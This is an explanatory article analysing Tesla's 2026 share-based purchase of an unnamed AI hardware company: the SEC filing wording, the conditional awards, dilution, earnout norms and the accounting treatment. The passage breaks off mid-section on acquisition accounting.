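# How Tesla structured its 2026 purchase of an unnamed AI hardware company

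## What Tesla disclosed, from the April agreement to the later filings

In April 2026, Tesla agreed to buy an AI hardware company, which it did not name, for up to $2.00 billion, entirely in Tesla shares and share awards. About $1.8 billion of that depended on people staying in their jobs, the company's technology being successfully put into use, or both. The purchase closed by the end of June at $1.95 billion, with $1.73 billion still conditional. Tesla judged the performance conditions "improbable" in its accounts for that quarter.

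Tesla finished designing its own AI5 chip on 15 April and was working with SpaceX on a chip factory called Terafab, according to Electrek's *Tesla (TSLA) quietly discloses $2 billion AI hardware company acquisition buried in filing* (2026). Tesla has not explained how the purchase fits with either project. Nearly everything public about the deal comes from two short passages in Tesla's quarterly reports, so their exact wording matters more than usual.

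### Quarterly reports, shares and awards

After each of the first three quarters of its financial year, a company listed on a US exchange files a 10-Q report with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator. An annual report, the 10-K, covers the full year. A 10-Q contains unaudited financial statements, numbered notes that explain them, and management's discussion of the quarter.

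Tesla's first-quarter financial statements run to 31 March 2026, but Tesla filed its 10-Q about three weeks later. Companies report important events from that gap in a note headed "Subsequent Events". Tesla signed the hardware agreement in April, so the deal appears in that note and in none of the first-quarter figures. Tesla's other $2 billion transaction of the spring, a purchase of SpaceX stock, does appear in the figures because Tesla paid cash for the stake in March. The quarter's cash-flow statement lists it as an outflow of $2,002 million.

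Tesla offered to pay for the hardware company with common stock and equity awards. Holders of common stock, a company's ordinary shares, own a small part of the business and can usually vote and sell their shares. An equity award is a right to receive shares, or to buy them at a set price. Companies mostly give these awards to employees, who earn them over time or by reaching goals. An award "vests" when its holder has met the conditions and can no longer lose it. For example, a seller who receives 1,000 unrestricted shares at closing owns them that day, whatever she does next. But if an engineer receives an award of 1,000 shares that vests in equal parts over four years, and leaves after one year, he keeps 250 shares and loses the other 750.

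### The wording of Note 14

Tesla disclosed the agreement in April, in Note 14 of its *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the first quarter. The note is a single fifty-word sentence, alone on page 27. It is the last item in the financial statements and has no table or cross-reference to help a reader find it. Electrek reported that the note came after the management discussion, but that discussion starts on page 28.

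Tesla wrote that it had "entered into an agreement to acquire" the company, which describes signing a deal rather than closing it. Closing comes later, when the shares or assets change hands, and a deal can fail in between. Tesla gave no signing date more specific than "In April 2026", no expected closing date and no list of conditions that had to be met first. The signing must have taken place between 1 April and the day Tesla filed.

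Tesla describes the target company only as "an AI hardware company", which could mean a chip designer, a firm that packages and connects chips, or a start-up building complete AI processors. Press speculation has centred on DensityAI, a chip start-up with roots in Tesla's former Dojo supercomputer team, but Tesla has not confirmed the target's identity.

Tesla disclosed a maximum price but no minimum. The price was "up to $2.00 billion", of which "approximately $1.8 billion" was subject to conditions. The difference is about $0.2 billion, which Electrek called "guaranteed", a word that does not appear in the note. The difference is imprecise because Tesla gave the maximum to the nearest ten million dollars but the conditional part only to the nearest hundred million. If "approximately $1.8 billion" meant anything from $1.75 billion to $1.85 billion, the unconditional part at the full price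 was between $150 million and $250 million.

Tesla would pay "in Tesla common stock and equity awards", but the note doesn't give the amount of each. The common stock may well be the unconditional $0.2 billion and the awards the conditional $1.8 billion. But the conditional part could also include common stock, because a buyer can issue shares that the holder forfeits on leaving, and nothing in the note rules this out. The wording does exclude cash from the stated price, although Tesla ended March with $44.74 billion in cash and short-term investments, more than twenty times the maximum price.

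The money is subject to "certain service conditions and/or performance milestones", which Tesla did not describe. A service condition requires the holder to keep working for the company for a stated time, and a performance milestone requires a stated result. The "and/or" means that some awards may require only that the holder stays, some only that the technology succeeds, and some both. Tesla did not give amounts for any of these, so a reader cannot tell whether $1.7 billion depended on the technology or only $200 million did.

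The sentence ends with "dependent on the successful deployment of the company's technology". Grammatically, this could describe everything before it, but it makes far more sense applied to the milestones alone, since a service condition depends on whether somebody stays in a job. The technology is the target's, because "company" is written with a small c. Tesla defines "the Company", with a capital C, as itself in the first note to its accounts, and uses the capital at the start of the quoted sentence.

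Tesla did not say how it would measure "successful" deployment. Deployment could mean one working installation in a Tesla data centre or a chip in every new car, and the two would be years and many millions of units apart. Electrek inferred from the phrase that nobody had yet deployed the technology at scale. That is reasonable, since Tesla would have little reason to pay for a deployment that had already happened. But Tesla did not state this, and the milestone might equally refer to Tesla's own use of a product that has customers elsewhere.

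### When Tesla filed, and where else it mentioned the deal

Tesla published its first-quarter results on 22 April 2026 and held its call with investors that evening. Accounts differ on whether the 10-Q followed the same evening or the next day. Equibles, a website that lists companies' SEC filings, dates it 23 April. The two accounts can both be right, because the SEC generally dates a document submitted after 5:30 p.m. Eastern time to the next business day. In April 2024 and April 2025, the 10-Q was also dated one day after the filing that accompanied the results, so the gap was routine.

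Investors who relied on the results alone would have missed the deal. Tesla released the results with its *Q1 2026 Update* (2026), which the press calls the shareholder letter. Electrek reported that neither the letter nor the call mentioned the hardware purchase, although the letter discussed the SpaceX investment, a transaction of the same size, at length.

Electrek called this a deliberate choice and suggested that Tesla might be saving the news for a separate announcement, or might want little attention on the new shares it would have to issue. Tesla had made no separate announcement by the time the deal closed, which weakens the first explanation but is little evidence for the second. Electrek also acknowledged that the deal might not have been final in April, or that Tesla might have had competitive reasons to hide the target. Tesla has not given a reason.

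Tesla does not seem to have made a separate filing for the deal either. US companies use a form called an 8-K to report certain events soon after they occur. Equibles lists three 8-Ks from Tesla between the start of April and mid-July 2026, dated 2 April, 22 April and 2 July. Tesla filed 8-Ks on the same three dates in 2025, in line with its regular calendar of delivery figures and quarterly results, so none of them looks like a special notice about an acquisition. The list doesn't show whether the rules required such a notice.

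### The closing, as Tesla reported it in July

Tesla (2026) released its second-quarter results on 22 July. Two days later, Electrek's *Tesla quietly closes its secret ~$2 billion AI hardware deal* (2026) quoted the passage on the deal from Tesla's 10-Q for the quarter to 30 June. Tesla reported there that it had "acquired" the target, but again did not name it or issue a press release. Tesla signed the agreement no earlier than 1 April and closed the deal no later than 30 June, so the deal took at most thirteen weeks from signing to closing.

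| | First-quarter 10-Q (April 2026) | Second-quarter 10-Q (position at 30 June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Agreement signed, purchase not complete | Purchase complete |
| Total | Up to $2.00 billion | $1.95 billion |
| Conditional part | About $1.8 billion | $1.73 billion |
| Amount recorded as an asset | None | $222 million, for a patent and related technology |
| Expense recognised | None | None for the performance-based awards |

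The two columns describe the same deal. Tesla repeated its April wording on the conditions verbatim, and the amounts changed only a little. The total was $50 million (2.5%) below the ceiling, and Tesla gave no reason for the difference. The conditional share of the price fell from about 90% to just under 89%. The April figures gave only a rough value for the unconditional part, around $0.2 billion. The later figures put it at $0.22 billion ($1.95 billion less $1.73 billion), which agrees with the $222 million that Tesla recorded as an asset.

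Tesla's later wording drops "up to", which could mislead readers. Electrek accordingly wrote of a "final price" of $1.95 billion, "paid entirely in Tesla stock and equity awards". The price is final in that the deal has closed, but the sellers and employees are not guaranteed the full amount. Holders can still lose the $1.73 billion if they leave early or the technology does not reach its milestones, so for them $1.95 billion is a maximum, much as $2.00 billion was in April.

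The July passage also adds two details that Note 14 lacked. Tesla described the purchase as an "asset acquisition", an accounting category for deals in which the buyer gets assets rather than a whole business, and said the main asset was a patent with related developed technology.

Tesla also disclosed that it recognised no expense for the performance-based awards because "the performance conditions were determined to be improbable". That statement covers only the performance-based awards, whereas the $1.73 billion is subject to service conditions "and/or" milestones. If part of that sum depends on service alone, Tesla may have begun to record an expense for that part, which is why the last cell of the table does not simply read "none". Electrek read the statement as covering the whole $1.73 billion, which it described as depending on performance milestones.

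### The third-quarter filing

Tesla filed its next 10-Q, for the quarter to 30 September, on Wednesday 21 October. In April Tesla had attributed its planned capital spending to "our AI initiatives". *Tesla (TSLA) quietly cuts 2026 capex guidance to $20B* (Lambert, 2026) quotes the matching October passage, in which that phrase became "our SI initiatives" and "AI-enabled assets" became "SI-enabled assets". A search of the October filing for "AI hardware company" could therefore find nothing even if Tesla had repeated the disclosure.

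The deal is hard to trace in the balance sheet or on the cover of Tesla's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the third quarter. The balance sheet has no separate line for intangible assets, which are things of value without physical form, such as patents. The $222 million is most likely included in "other non-current assets", where it would make up less than 2% of the $12.6 billion total. The cover shows 3,952,757,946 shares outstanding on 15 October, about 197 million more than on 16 April. Nearly all of that increase took place in the first half of the year, for which Tesla reported shares issued for employee awards and for acquisitions as one figure, according to Electrek. The increase therefore can't be used to work out how many shares went to the target's owners and staff. At the early-July share price of about $408, 197 million shares would be worth some $80 billion, so this deal can account for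 only a small fraction of them.

The amounts in the table's right-hand column and Tesla's judgement that the milestones were improbable are both as of 30 June 2026. Tesla must reassess that judgement every quarter.

### What Tesla left out

Neither Note 14 nor the passage that Electrek quoted from the second-quarter 10-Q contains:

- the target's name, its owners or the size of its staff
- what the technology does, and which Tesla product or data centre it is for
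- the exact dates of signing and closing
- the number of shares and awards, and how the price divides between them
- how much of the conditional part depends on service, how much on milestones and how much on both
- how long people must stay, and which people
- what counts as "successful deployment", and by when it must happen

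## Paying in Tesla shares: the maximum price, the unconditional part and dilution

In April, Tesla agreed to pay up to $2.00 billion, about a tenth of it unconditionally. At closing, the maximum was $1.95 billion, of which $222 million (11%) was unconditional. If holders earn half of the conditional part, the deal will cost about $1.09 billion.

A one-line news flash on 23 July, Sina Finance's *特斯拉公司：第二季度通过资产收购收购了一家人工智能硬件公司* (2026), gave only the top figure and left out the conditions.

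### Whether the first $200 million was "guaranteed"

In April, Tesla had signed the agreement but not yet closed the deal, so Electrek's description of the unconditional part as "guaranteed" was too strong. Merger agreements usually let one side or the other withdraw if certain things go wrong before closing, such as a regulator objecting. If that had happened, the sellers would have kept their company and received no Tesla shares. Some agreements make the buyer pay a fee in that case, but Tesla did not say whether this one did.

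The word fits better after closing, but not perfectly. Tesla paid in shares, whose value isn't guaranteed. At Tesla's closing price of $404.66 on 16 June, $222 million was about 549,000 shares. Five weeks later, after a sharp fall in the price, the same shares were worth about $178 million. Buyers also often hold back some of the price for a year or so, in case the sellers' statements about their company turn out to be false. Tesla hasn't said whether it did this. "Unconditional" is therefore the safer word, and it means only that the service conditions and milestones don't apply to this part.

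### Why Tesla might pay in shares

Tesla has not explained why it paid in shares when it had $44.7 billion in cash and short-term investments.

Tesla may have chosen to pay in shares to save cash for its factories and computing equipment. In its April filing, Tesla wrote that it intended to keep "a strong balance sheet and sufficient liquidity" while it invested in AI and manufacturing. Capital spending reached a record $5.79 billion in the second quarter, more than double the first-quarter figure, according to S&P Global's *Tesla shares slide as multibillion-dollar capex surge commences* (2026). Tesla's operations generated $4.7 billion in cash that quarter, so its free cash flow (operating cash less capital spending) was about minus $1.1 billion.

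In July, Tesla forecast more than $25 billion of capital spending for 2026, and its finance chief expected spending to keep growing for "2 to 3 years", as PBS reported. In September it opened a $30 billion credit line, which *Tesla takes on $30 billion in credit as it approaches unprofitability* (Dow, 2026) linked to falling profits and rising investment. In October it cut its 2026 spending forecast to $20 billion.

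Paying in cash would have made little difference to Tesla's reserves. Under the same conditions, Tesla would have owed only $222 million at closing, about 0.5% of the cash it held in March. The remaining $1.73 billion would have fallen due later, and only if the conditions were met. By 30 September Tesla held $45.4 billion, slightly more than in March. Saving cash may have been a side benefit, but Tesla could have paid the whole price without borrowing.

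Paying in shares rather than cash also gives the sellers a financial interest in how Tesla does afterwards, at least until they sell the shares. This incentive is weak because a small hardware team would struggle to move Tesla's stock market value, which was about $1.4 trillion in July, by even 1%. The conditions on the awards give the team a much more direct reason to make the technology work.

A buyer may also prefer to pay in shares if it thinks the market overvalues them. Suppose Tesla's directors believed that a $400 share was really worth $200. By their estimate, $222 million of shares would then cost existing holders only $111 million. If they believed the share was worth $800, the same payment would cost holders $444 million, and cash would be the better choice. The top reader comment under Electrek's July article calls it rational to buy things with "overpriced shares".

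Tesla's shares were expensive relative to its profits. It earned 32 cents a share in the second quarter, according to Shepparton News (2026), an Australian newspaper. At that rate, a price of $364 was more than 280 times a year's earnings. But this doesn't show that Tesla's directors thought the price too high, because investors who pay it are betting on robotaxis and robots that earn little today. The sellers could also see this ratio and could have asked for more shares to make up for the risk.

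### What the shares cost existing holders

When a company issues new shares, each existing share becomes a smaller fraction of the company, which is called dilution. Unlike a cash payment, a payment in shares costs existing shareholders more if the company does well, because the new holders share in later gains.

The dilution from this deal is small. Tesla's shares traded at $363.98 after the market closed on 22 July, the day of its second-quarter results. At that price, $1.95 billion is about 5.4 million shares. Tesla had 3.76 billion shares outstanding in April, so the new shares would increase the total by 0.14%. An investor who owned 1% of Tesla would own 0.9986% afterwards. For someone with $10,000 of Tesla stock, that is a loss of about $14, in return for a tiny stake in the company Tesla bought.

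That figure assumes that holders earn every award. The unconditional part alone comes to about 610,000 shares, or 0.016%.

The exact share price makes little difference to the dilution. Tesla closed the deal by the end of June, when its share price was higher than in late July. At the 16 June price of $404.66, the full amount would be 4.8 million shares, or 0.13%. The shares fell 13% on 23 July, S&P Global reported, to roughly $325. At that price, the full amount would be 6.0 million shares, or 0.16%.

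The April count includes about 520 million restricted shares that Tesla had issued to its chief executive, Elon Musk, but that he had not yet earned. Without them, Tesla had about 3.24 billion shares, and 5.4 million new ones would add a somewhat larger 0.17%.

Second, the calculation treats every award as a plain share, but some could be options, which are rights to buy shares at a set price. An option is worth less than a share, so awards of the same dollar value would cover more shares. If the whole $1.73 billion were options worth half the share price each, they would cover about 9.5 million shares. Together with the unconditional part, they would add 0.27% to Tesla's share count, and the holders would have to pay Tesla to exercise them.

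### Why Tesla's share count rose by 198 million

Tesla's share count rose by about 198 million in the first half of the year, far more than this deal could explain. Electrek concluded from the increase that shareholders were "diluting themselves by hundreds of millions of shares" to fund deals they could not see.

Nearly all of the rise came from Musk's pay. In 2018, Tesla granted him a large package of options, which a court later struck down. In August 2025, during the appeal, Tesla's board gave him an interim award of 96 million restricted shares. He forfeited it in April 2026 because the 2018 package had been reinstated, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) explained. Tesla's *Form S-8* (2026) then registered 303,960,630 shares for the 2018 options.

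Musk exercised all of these options on 16 June at $23.34 a share, according to Electrek's *Elon Musk gets a $116 billion Tesla payday*. He owed about $7.1 billion but paid no cash. Tesla instead withheld 17,531,857 of the shares, according to Teslarati's *Elon Musk just collected a $116 billion Tesla payday* (2026). Those shares were worth that amount at the day's closing price.

| Event in 2026 | Effect on Tesla's share count |
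|---|---|
| Musk forfeits the interim award, 21 April | −96,000,000 |
| Musk exercises the 2018 options, 16 June | +303,960,630 |
| Tesla keeps back shares to cover the cost, 16 June | −17,531,857 |
| Net change | +190,428,773 |

In *Schedule 13G*, a form on which large shareholders report their holdings, Musk (2026) confirmed that he had forfeited 96 million shares and received 286,428,773 after the deduction. He must keep working for Tesla to earn the new shares, but they already carry votes and count as outstanding.

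The net change of 190 million shares is about 96% of the 198 million that Electrek reported. That leaves fewer than 8 million shares for everything else in the half-year, including this acquisition and awards to all other Tesla employees.

The share counts on the covers of Tesla's filings lead to a similar conclusion. Between 16 April and 15 October the total rose by 197,034,075 shares, or 6,605,302 without Musk's 190,428,773. Tesla issued about 4 million shares for employee awards in the first quarter, so two more quarters at a similar pace would account for most or all of the remainder. Tesla therefore seems unlikely to have issued all the shares for the hardware deal by October. Most of the deal's awards are probably promises of future shares, which aren't included in the count until they vest.

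Electrek's claim is therefore wrong for deals like this one. At $364 a share, 198 million shares is about 37 times the number that the full $1.95 billion could buy. Tesla's share price would have to fall below $19.50 for the deal to require more than 100 million shares. Electrek also grouped the deal with the SpaceX investment, for which Tesla issued no shares. Electrek's complaint that shareholders cannot see what Tesla bought is still valid because it does not depend on the number of shares.

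Tesla's ordinary stock pay costs shareholders more than this acquisition. Its stock-based compensation, the expense it records for paying people in its own shares, was $2.18 billion in the first half of 2026. That exceeds the deal's maximum price, and Tesla has this expense every year.

### Awards fixed in shares and awards fixed in dollars

The calculations so far convert dollars into shares at a single price. But awards may take years to vest, and the share price will change in that time. The effect of that change depends on whether the agreement promises a number of shares or an amount of money.

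Suppose an engineer receives an award worth $100 million when the share price is $364. If the award is fixed in shares, she will get about 275,000 shares whatever happens to the price. If it is fixed in dollars, she will get $100 million worth of shares, and Tesla will work out the number when the award vests.

| Share price at vesting | Award fixed in shares | Award fixed in dollars |
|---|---|---|
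| $182 (down by half) | 275,000 shares, worth $50 million | 549,000 shares, worth $100 million |
| $364 (unchanged) | 275,000 shares, worth $100 million | 275,000 shares, worth $100 million |
| $546 (up by half) | 275,000 shares, worth $150 million | 183,000 shares, worth $100 million |

If the award is a fixed number of shares, the engineer gains or loses as the share price changes, and existing shareholders know the dilution in advance. If it is a fixed dollar amount, she knows what she will receive, but existing shareholders bear the risk, because Tesla must issue twice as many shares if the price halves. Companies often combine the two by promising a dollar amount and converting it into a fixed number of shares when they grant the award.

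Tesla did not say which method it used, either in its April note or in the passage that Electrek quoted from the second-quarter filing. Both give the price in dollars, but Tesla could have calculated that figure by multiplying a fixed number of shares by the share price on a particular day.

The choice also affects whether "up to $2.00 billion" is a ceiling on what holders can receive. It is if the awards are fixed in dollars, but if they are fixed in shares, the ceiling applies only to their value on the day Tesla measured it. For example, if the $1.73 billion represented a fixed number of shares at $364, and the price rose to $546 before they vested, those shares would be worth about $2.6 billion. The number of shares, and so the dilution, would not change.

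A fixed number of shares could also explain why the price fell from $2.00 billion at signing to $1.95 billion at closing. A 2.5% fall in Tesla's share price would have been enough. The same fall would also fit the separate parts of the price, since $1.73 billion at closing would have been about $1.77 billion in April, and $222 million would have been about $228 million. Tesla could fairly have rounded the larger part to "approximately $1.8 billion", leaving about $0.2 billion.

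But other explanations fit just as well. Some employees may have turned down jobs at Tesla and lost their awards, or the two sides may have agreed on a lower price. The deal may also never have been likely to reach its maximum price. Tesla has not given a reason. It has also not disclosed the signing and closing dates, which would let readers check the share-price explanation.

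## Service conditions and deployment milestones

If the target's whole team stays at Tesla but its technology never reaches a product or a data centre, the deal would cost Tesla between $222 million and nearly $1.95 billion, depending on how much of the $1.73 billion conditional part requires only service.

### What each condition protects against

A buyer can't stop employees from resigning, but a service condition can make it expensive for them to leave. This protects the buyer because the designers of a new chip know which ideas they tried and dropped and which faults they have yet to fix, and they rarely write all of this down.

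US accounting rules on share-based pay define a service condition as one that "depends solely on" a person working for the company, or supplying it with goods or services, for a set period. Deloitte's *3.4 Vesting Conditions*, which reproduces the rules, gives the example of an award that vests after four years of continued service. An engineer who stays all four years earns the award even if the product fails.

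A milestone protects the buyer against technology that doesn't work, or that works but never goes into use. Accountants call it a performance condition. According to Aon's *EITF Issue 13-D Explained*, an employee must work for a stated or implied period, and a target that relates only to the employer's own operations must be met. Later wording, which PwC reproduces, also covers outside suppliers. Getting a chip running in Tesla's cars or data centres would be such a target, but the rules treat a share-price target separately, as a "market condition". Tesla mentioned no share-price target in this deal.

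In accounting terms, an award with a performance condition always requires some work from its holder, but the holder may not have to be employed when the company reaches the target. An employee could work for two years, retire, and receive the award when the company reaches the target a year later. Aon explains that companies could account for such awards in more than one way until a standard-setting task force ruled that the target counts as a performance condition.

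### One $100 million award under three contracts

The "and/or" in Tesla's filings allows three kinds of contract. Suppose Tesla grants an engineer an award worth $100 million, its share price stays the same, and the chip ships in the third year or not at all.

Under a service-only contract, a quarter of the award vests at the end of each of the next four years. Under a milestone-only contract, the whole award vests on the day the chip ships, even if the engineer has left Tesla. Under a contract that requires both, the whole award vests after four years if the engineer is still at Tesla and the chip has shipped.

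| Contract | Engineer leaves after one year, chip ships | Engineer stays four years, chip never ships |
|---|---|---|
| Service only | $25 million | $100 million |
| Milestone only | $100 million | $0 |
| Both | $0 | $0 |

All three contracts pay $100 million if the engineer stays and the chip ships. Under the service-only contract, Tesla can end up paying in full for a chip it never uses, while the milestone-only contract can pay the full amount to an engineer who left long before the chip was ready. Requiring both conditions avoids these outcomes but leaves the engineer with all the risk.

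An engineer should therefore want a much larger award if it depends on both service and a deployment milestone. Suppose she has an 80% chance of staying for four years and would otherwise leave after one, and the chip has a 50% chance of shipping whether she stays or not. On average, the service-only contract would pay her $85 million, the milestone-only contract $50 million, and the contract with both conditions $40 million. Tesla would have to promise about $212 million with both conditions to match the service-only average. A large maximum price can therefore reflect difficult conditions as much as valuable technology.

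Small changes in a contract's wording can also greatly affect the payout. Tesla could count a quarter of the award as meeting the service condition each year, and pay the accumulated portion once the chip ships. The engineer who left after one year would then receive $25 million instead of nothing, even though both versions of the contract require service and deployment.

At least some of the conditional part depends on milestones, because the July passage that Electrek quoted refers to "performance-based awards". If $500 million of it depended only on continued service, a team that stayed would earn that sum even if Tesla never used the technology. With the unconditional $222 million, Tesla would then have paid $722 million for technology it didn't use.

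### Who can receive each kind

Only employees, consultants and others who supply Tesla with goods or services can meet a service condition. A venture capital fund that only owned shares in the target could not, so Tesla must have paid outside investors from the unconditional part or promised them payments that depend only on the milestones.

If Tesla made no such promises to investors, they received at most $222 million in total, and less if founders and staff shared in that money. For example, if investors owned 60% of the target and Tesla paid every owner the same amount per share, they received about $133 million. Whether that was a good return depends on how much they had invested, which nobody can look up for an unnamed company.

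The performance-based awards probably went to people who work for Tesla or supply it with services, because the July passage discusses them as stock-based compensation. Tesla also gives such awards to its existing staff. At the end of March, those awards covered 13.6 million shares, not counting the chief executive's award. At the late-July price, $1.73 billion would be about 4.8 million shares.

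Founders are both owners and employees, so a buyer often asks them to earn part of their sale proceeds again by staying, an arrangement called re-vesting. Suppose a founder owns outright a stake worth $60 million. She takes $10 million of Tesla shares at closing and agrees to earn the other $50 million in equal parts over four years. If she leaves after one year, she keeps $22.5 million and loses $37.5 million.

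Tesla made a similar arrangement with Elon Musk in April, the same month as the hardware agreement. He had already earned his 2018 options in full, but Tesla said its board added a service condition to the shares he would receive for them. He must remain chief executive, or an executive in charge of product development or operations, until 19 January 2028, and then hold the shares for five years. Tesla wrote that the agreement gave him "no additional economic benefit".

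If the target's founders accepted such terms, part of the $1.73 billion is payment for shares they already owned, although they can still lose it by leaving. The conditional part therefore may not all be pay for future work.

Re-vesting alone does not reduce what outside investors receive. They receive less if the buyer lowers the price for everyone's shares and gives the difference to staff as new awards. With the 60% stake in the earlier example, moving $100 million this way would cost investors $60 million. Founders who planned to stay might gain from the change, so the people negotiating the sale would not all want the same split.

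### How often earnouts pay

In an earnout, the buyer of a business pays the sellers part of the price at closing and the rest only if the business reaches a target after the sale (S&P Global, 2025). If a company were sold with a $100 million earnout for shipping a chip, a fund that had owned 60% of the shares would receive $60 million when the chip shipped. A founder who had resigned in the first month after the sale would normally still receive his share. He would lose an award with a service condition, which requires the holder to keep working for the company, and the fund could never have held one because it was not an employee.

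Part of the conditional $1.73 billion could be an earnout if outside sellers are due more Tesla shares on deployment, although Tesla did not use that word in April or in the passage that Electrek quoted in July. The conditional part is very large for an ordinary earnout. It is 779% of the unconditional part, while the median maximum earnout was 57% of the closing payment among 2025 deals with closing payments of $50 million or less, according to SRS Acquiom's *M&A Earnout and Milestone Trends* (2026). The size is easier to explain if much of the money is awards to staff.

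SRS Acquiom represents selling shareholders in private-company deals, so it can see what buyers pay after closing. It found earnouts in 24% of 2025 deals outside life sciences. The rate was 22% for deals for technology companies, but only 6% for deals worth more than $750 million. The overall rate was 33% in 2023 and 22% in 2024, according to the law firm Fasken's *Private M&A Deal Trends to Watch* (2026).

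Sellers usually receive much less than the maximum. SRS Acquiom studied 100 deals with earnouts, again outside life sciences, that closed between 2021 and mid-2024. Buyers had paid something in 59% of them, but total payments were only 21% of the maximum. Where buyers paid anything, sellers typically received about half of the maximum. If all the earnouts had been the same size, the total would have been about 30%, so the largest earnouts probably paid a smaller share of their maximum than the typical one. The 21% counts only payments made by the time of the study, and some of the newer deals may have paid more since.

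If holders earned 21% of Tesla's conditional part, they would receive about $363 million, and the whole deal would cost about $585 million. This forecast is weak because most deals in the sample were probably far smaller than Tesla's. Service-only awards should also pay out more often than earnouts, since people control whether they resign.

Life-sciences deals may be a better comparison because their milestones often depend on whether a new technology works, such as whether a drug passes a trial. SRS Acquiom looked at nearly 350 of these deals closed since 2008 and found that buyers paid something on 22% of the milestones that had come due, and paid 19% of the dollars at stake.

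These low rates may reflect sellers who were too optimistic rather than buyers who cheated, since the two sides often agree on an earnout because they disagree about the company's prospects. But buyers and sellers do often end up in dispute. The consulting firm BRG's *M&A Disputes Report 2026* (2026) surveyed more than 200 lawyers, private equity professionals and corporate finance advisers. Asked which deal terms and processes featured most in disputes during 2025, 35% chose earnouts and other obligations after closing, up from 24% a year earlier. More of them, 46%, chose problems with the buyer's checks before the deal.

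BRG's survey measures how often earnouts feature in disputes, so it can't show what proportion of earnouts lead to one. Kevin Hagon, a director at BRG, suggested that the rise may be a delayed effect of deals made after the pandemic or during the later jump in interest rates, when companies were hard to value. Earnouts from those deals are now coming due. Tesla's milestones could lead to similar disputes with employees as well as former owners.

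### What "successful deployment" could mean

Tesla set precise milestones in Musk's 2025 pay award, including 1 million robotaxis "in commercial operation" and 20 million vehicles delivered. According to Tesla, directors with no personal interest must certify each result, and any shares Musk has not earned lapse ten years after the grant. The sentence about the hardware deal includes no number or deadline and does not identify who will judge the results. But it summarises a contract that is not public, and the contract may be as precise as the pay award.

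The buyer controls the products and the test data, so it is usually the first to judge whether a target has been met, and it must also pay if it has. The directors who certify Musk's award are at least separate from Musk, who benefits from it. In the hardware deal, a Tesla executive, the board or an outside engineer could make the final decision, and the choice could affect how a borderline result is judged.

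Whether the team meets a deployment milestone depends on where the contract requires the chip to be used, and how widely. Tesla's April filing describes several places where a new chip could go, including its cars, its Optimus robots and Cortex, the computing clusters at its Texas factory that train its AI models. If 2,000 of the target's chips were running in Cortex by the end of 2028 but none were in cars, the team would meet a milestone that required regular use in any Tesla data centre, but miss one that required the chips to provide half of Cortex's computing capacity or to be in 100,000 cars.

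The word "successful" adds another test. A chip might run for six months before Tesla withdraws it because of overheating. A contract could prevent a dispute over whether that counts as success by setting a minimum speed, a maximum failure rate and a period over which the chip must meet both.

It may also become hard to identify "the company's technology." If Tesla's engineers put the target's patented memory design into Tesla's own AI6 chip and discarded everything else, the target's team could say that Tesla had deployed the target's technology, and Tesla could reply that it had deployed AI6. The two groups' contributions become harder to separate the longer their engineers work together.

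No earnout period in the 2024 deals covered by ABF Journal exceeded four years. Four years would be tight for a new chip, which can take several years to go from design to mass production. Fixing a serious fault in the first version could take up most of that time. A longer deadline would allow more time to get the technology working, but staff would wait longer for their money and existing shareholders would face possible dilution for longer.

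Tesla could cancel the project for reasons unrelated to the quality of the technology. In April it warned that its capital spending might vary with the "overall priority among projects". A contract could make a $100 million award lapse on cancellation, or it could treat the milestone as met and give the engineer the full amount. A compromise would remove the milestone but keep the service condition, so the engineer could still earn the award by staying.

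### Incentives on each side, and the usual contract terms

A milestone payment can give the buyer a reason not to use what it bought. Suppose the target's chip would save Tesla $1 billion compared with its next-best option, but using it would trigger $1.5 billion of awards. Tesla's existing shareholders would be $500 million better off if the company used the next-best option, even though it would choose the chip if there were no awards.

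Tesla would have good reasons not to behave this way. The engineers might leave, other start-ups might demand more money at closing, and the holders might sue. Managers may also care less about issuing shares than about spending cash. But the temptation grows with the size of the award.

By contrast, a large milestone award gives the team's engineers a reason to argue for their own chip even when AI6 would be better. They may also rush out the smallest version that counts as deployed, or play down faults until they are paid. If the milestone comes to look hopeless, the award no longer gives them a reason to stay. An engineer who shared Tesla's July view that the performance conditions were "improbable" would see little value in waiting for them.

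A service-only award would still keep that engineer at Tesla, but would give her no direct reason to finish the chip. Some people stay until their awards vest while doing little work, a practice known in Silicon Valley as "rest and vest". Tesla could also save money by dismissing someone shortly before a vesting date. A buyer may combine service and milestone conditions in one award, or grant some awards of each kind, to limit these problems.

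Contracts commonly deal with such risks through the terms below. Tesla's agreement is not public, so it is not known which of these terms, if any, it contains.

| Risk | Usual contract term | What the two sides may still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer shelves the technology to avoid paying | A duty to make reasonable efforts, or a ban on acting in order to avoid payment | How much effort is reasonable, or what the buyer's motive was |
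| Buyer cancels the project for other reasons | Full or partial vesting on cancellation | Whether a long delay amounts to cancellation |
| Buyer dismisses people before they vest | Early vesting on dismissal without cause | What counts as cause |
| Team ships a token version | Minimum volume and performance over a set period | Whether the tests were fair |
| The two sides disagree about the result | Access to the data and a decision by an outside expert | Which questions the expert may decide |

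Early vesting on dismissal is a familiar term, and the accounting rules cover it. Deloitte notes that a term allowing early vesting on death, disability or dismissal without cause is itself a service condition. An engineer with this protection could lose her award by resigning, but she would not lose it if Tesla closed her department.

The duty to make efforts is harder to apply. Life-sciences contracts often require "commercially reasonable efforts", and SRS Acquiom reports that recent Delaware court decisions have drawn more attention to the phrase, including in other industries. Contracts define it differently. One might compare the buyer's efforts with those it makes for its own similar products, and another with those of a typical company in the industry. If Tesla regularly cancelled its own chips at an early stage, dropping the target's chip might meet the first standard but not the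 second.

A contract can also reduce the temptation on both sides by splitting the payment into steps. Accounting rules allow a performance condition to change the number of shares in an award, according to Deloitte's *4.6 Conditions That Affect Factors Other Than Vesting or Exercisability*, so a milestone doesn't have to be all or nothing. For example, a $100 million award could pay $25 million for every 25,000 chips in use. Tesla would weigh the value of deploying each batch against a $25 million payment, and a team that reached 50,000 chips would still receive $50 million.

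## What Tesla recorded as an asset and what it treats as pay

Whether people must keep working to receive their Tesla shares also affects how Tesla accounts for the payment. Tesla recorded a $222 million asset, which excludes the $1.73 billion conditional part of the payment. It treats at least some of that conditional part as pay for future work.

The $222 million is the amount US accounting rules let Tesla record at closing. It does not measure what the engineers are worth or what the technology may earn.

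### Buying a business and buying assets

US accounting rules for acquisitions (ASC 805) distinguish between buying a business and buying assets. A bakery with its staff, recipes and customers is a business, while an oven is an asset. Buying a start-up with one patent and a few engineers could count as either.

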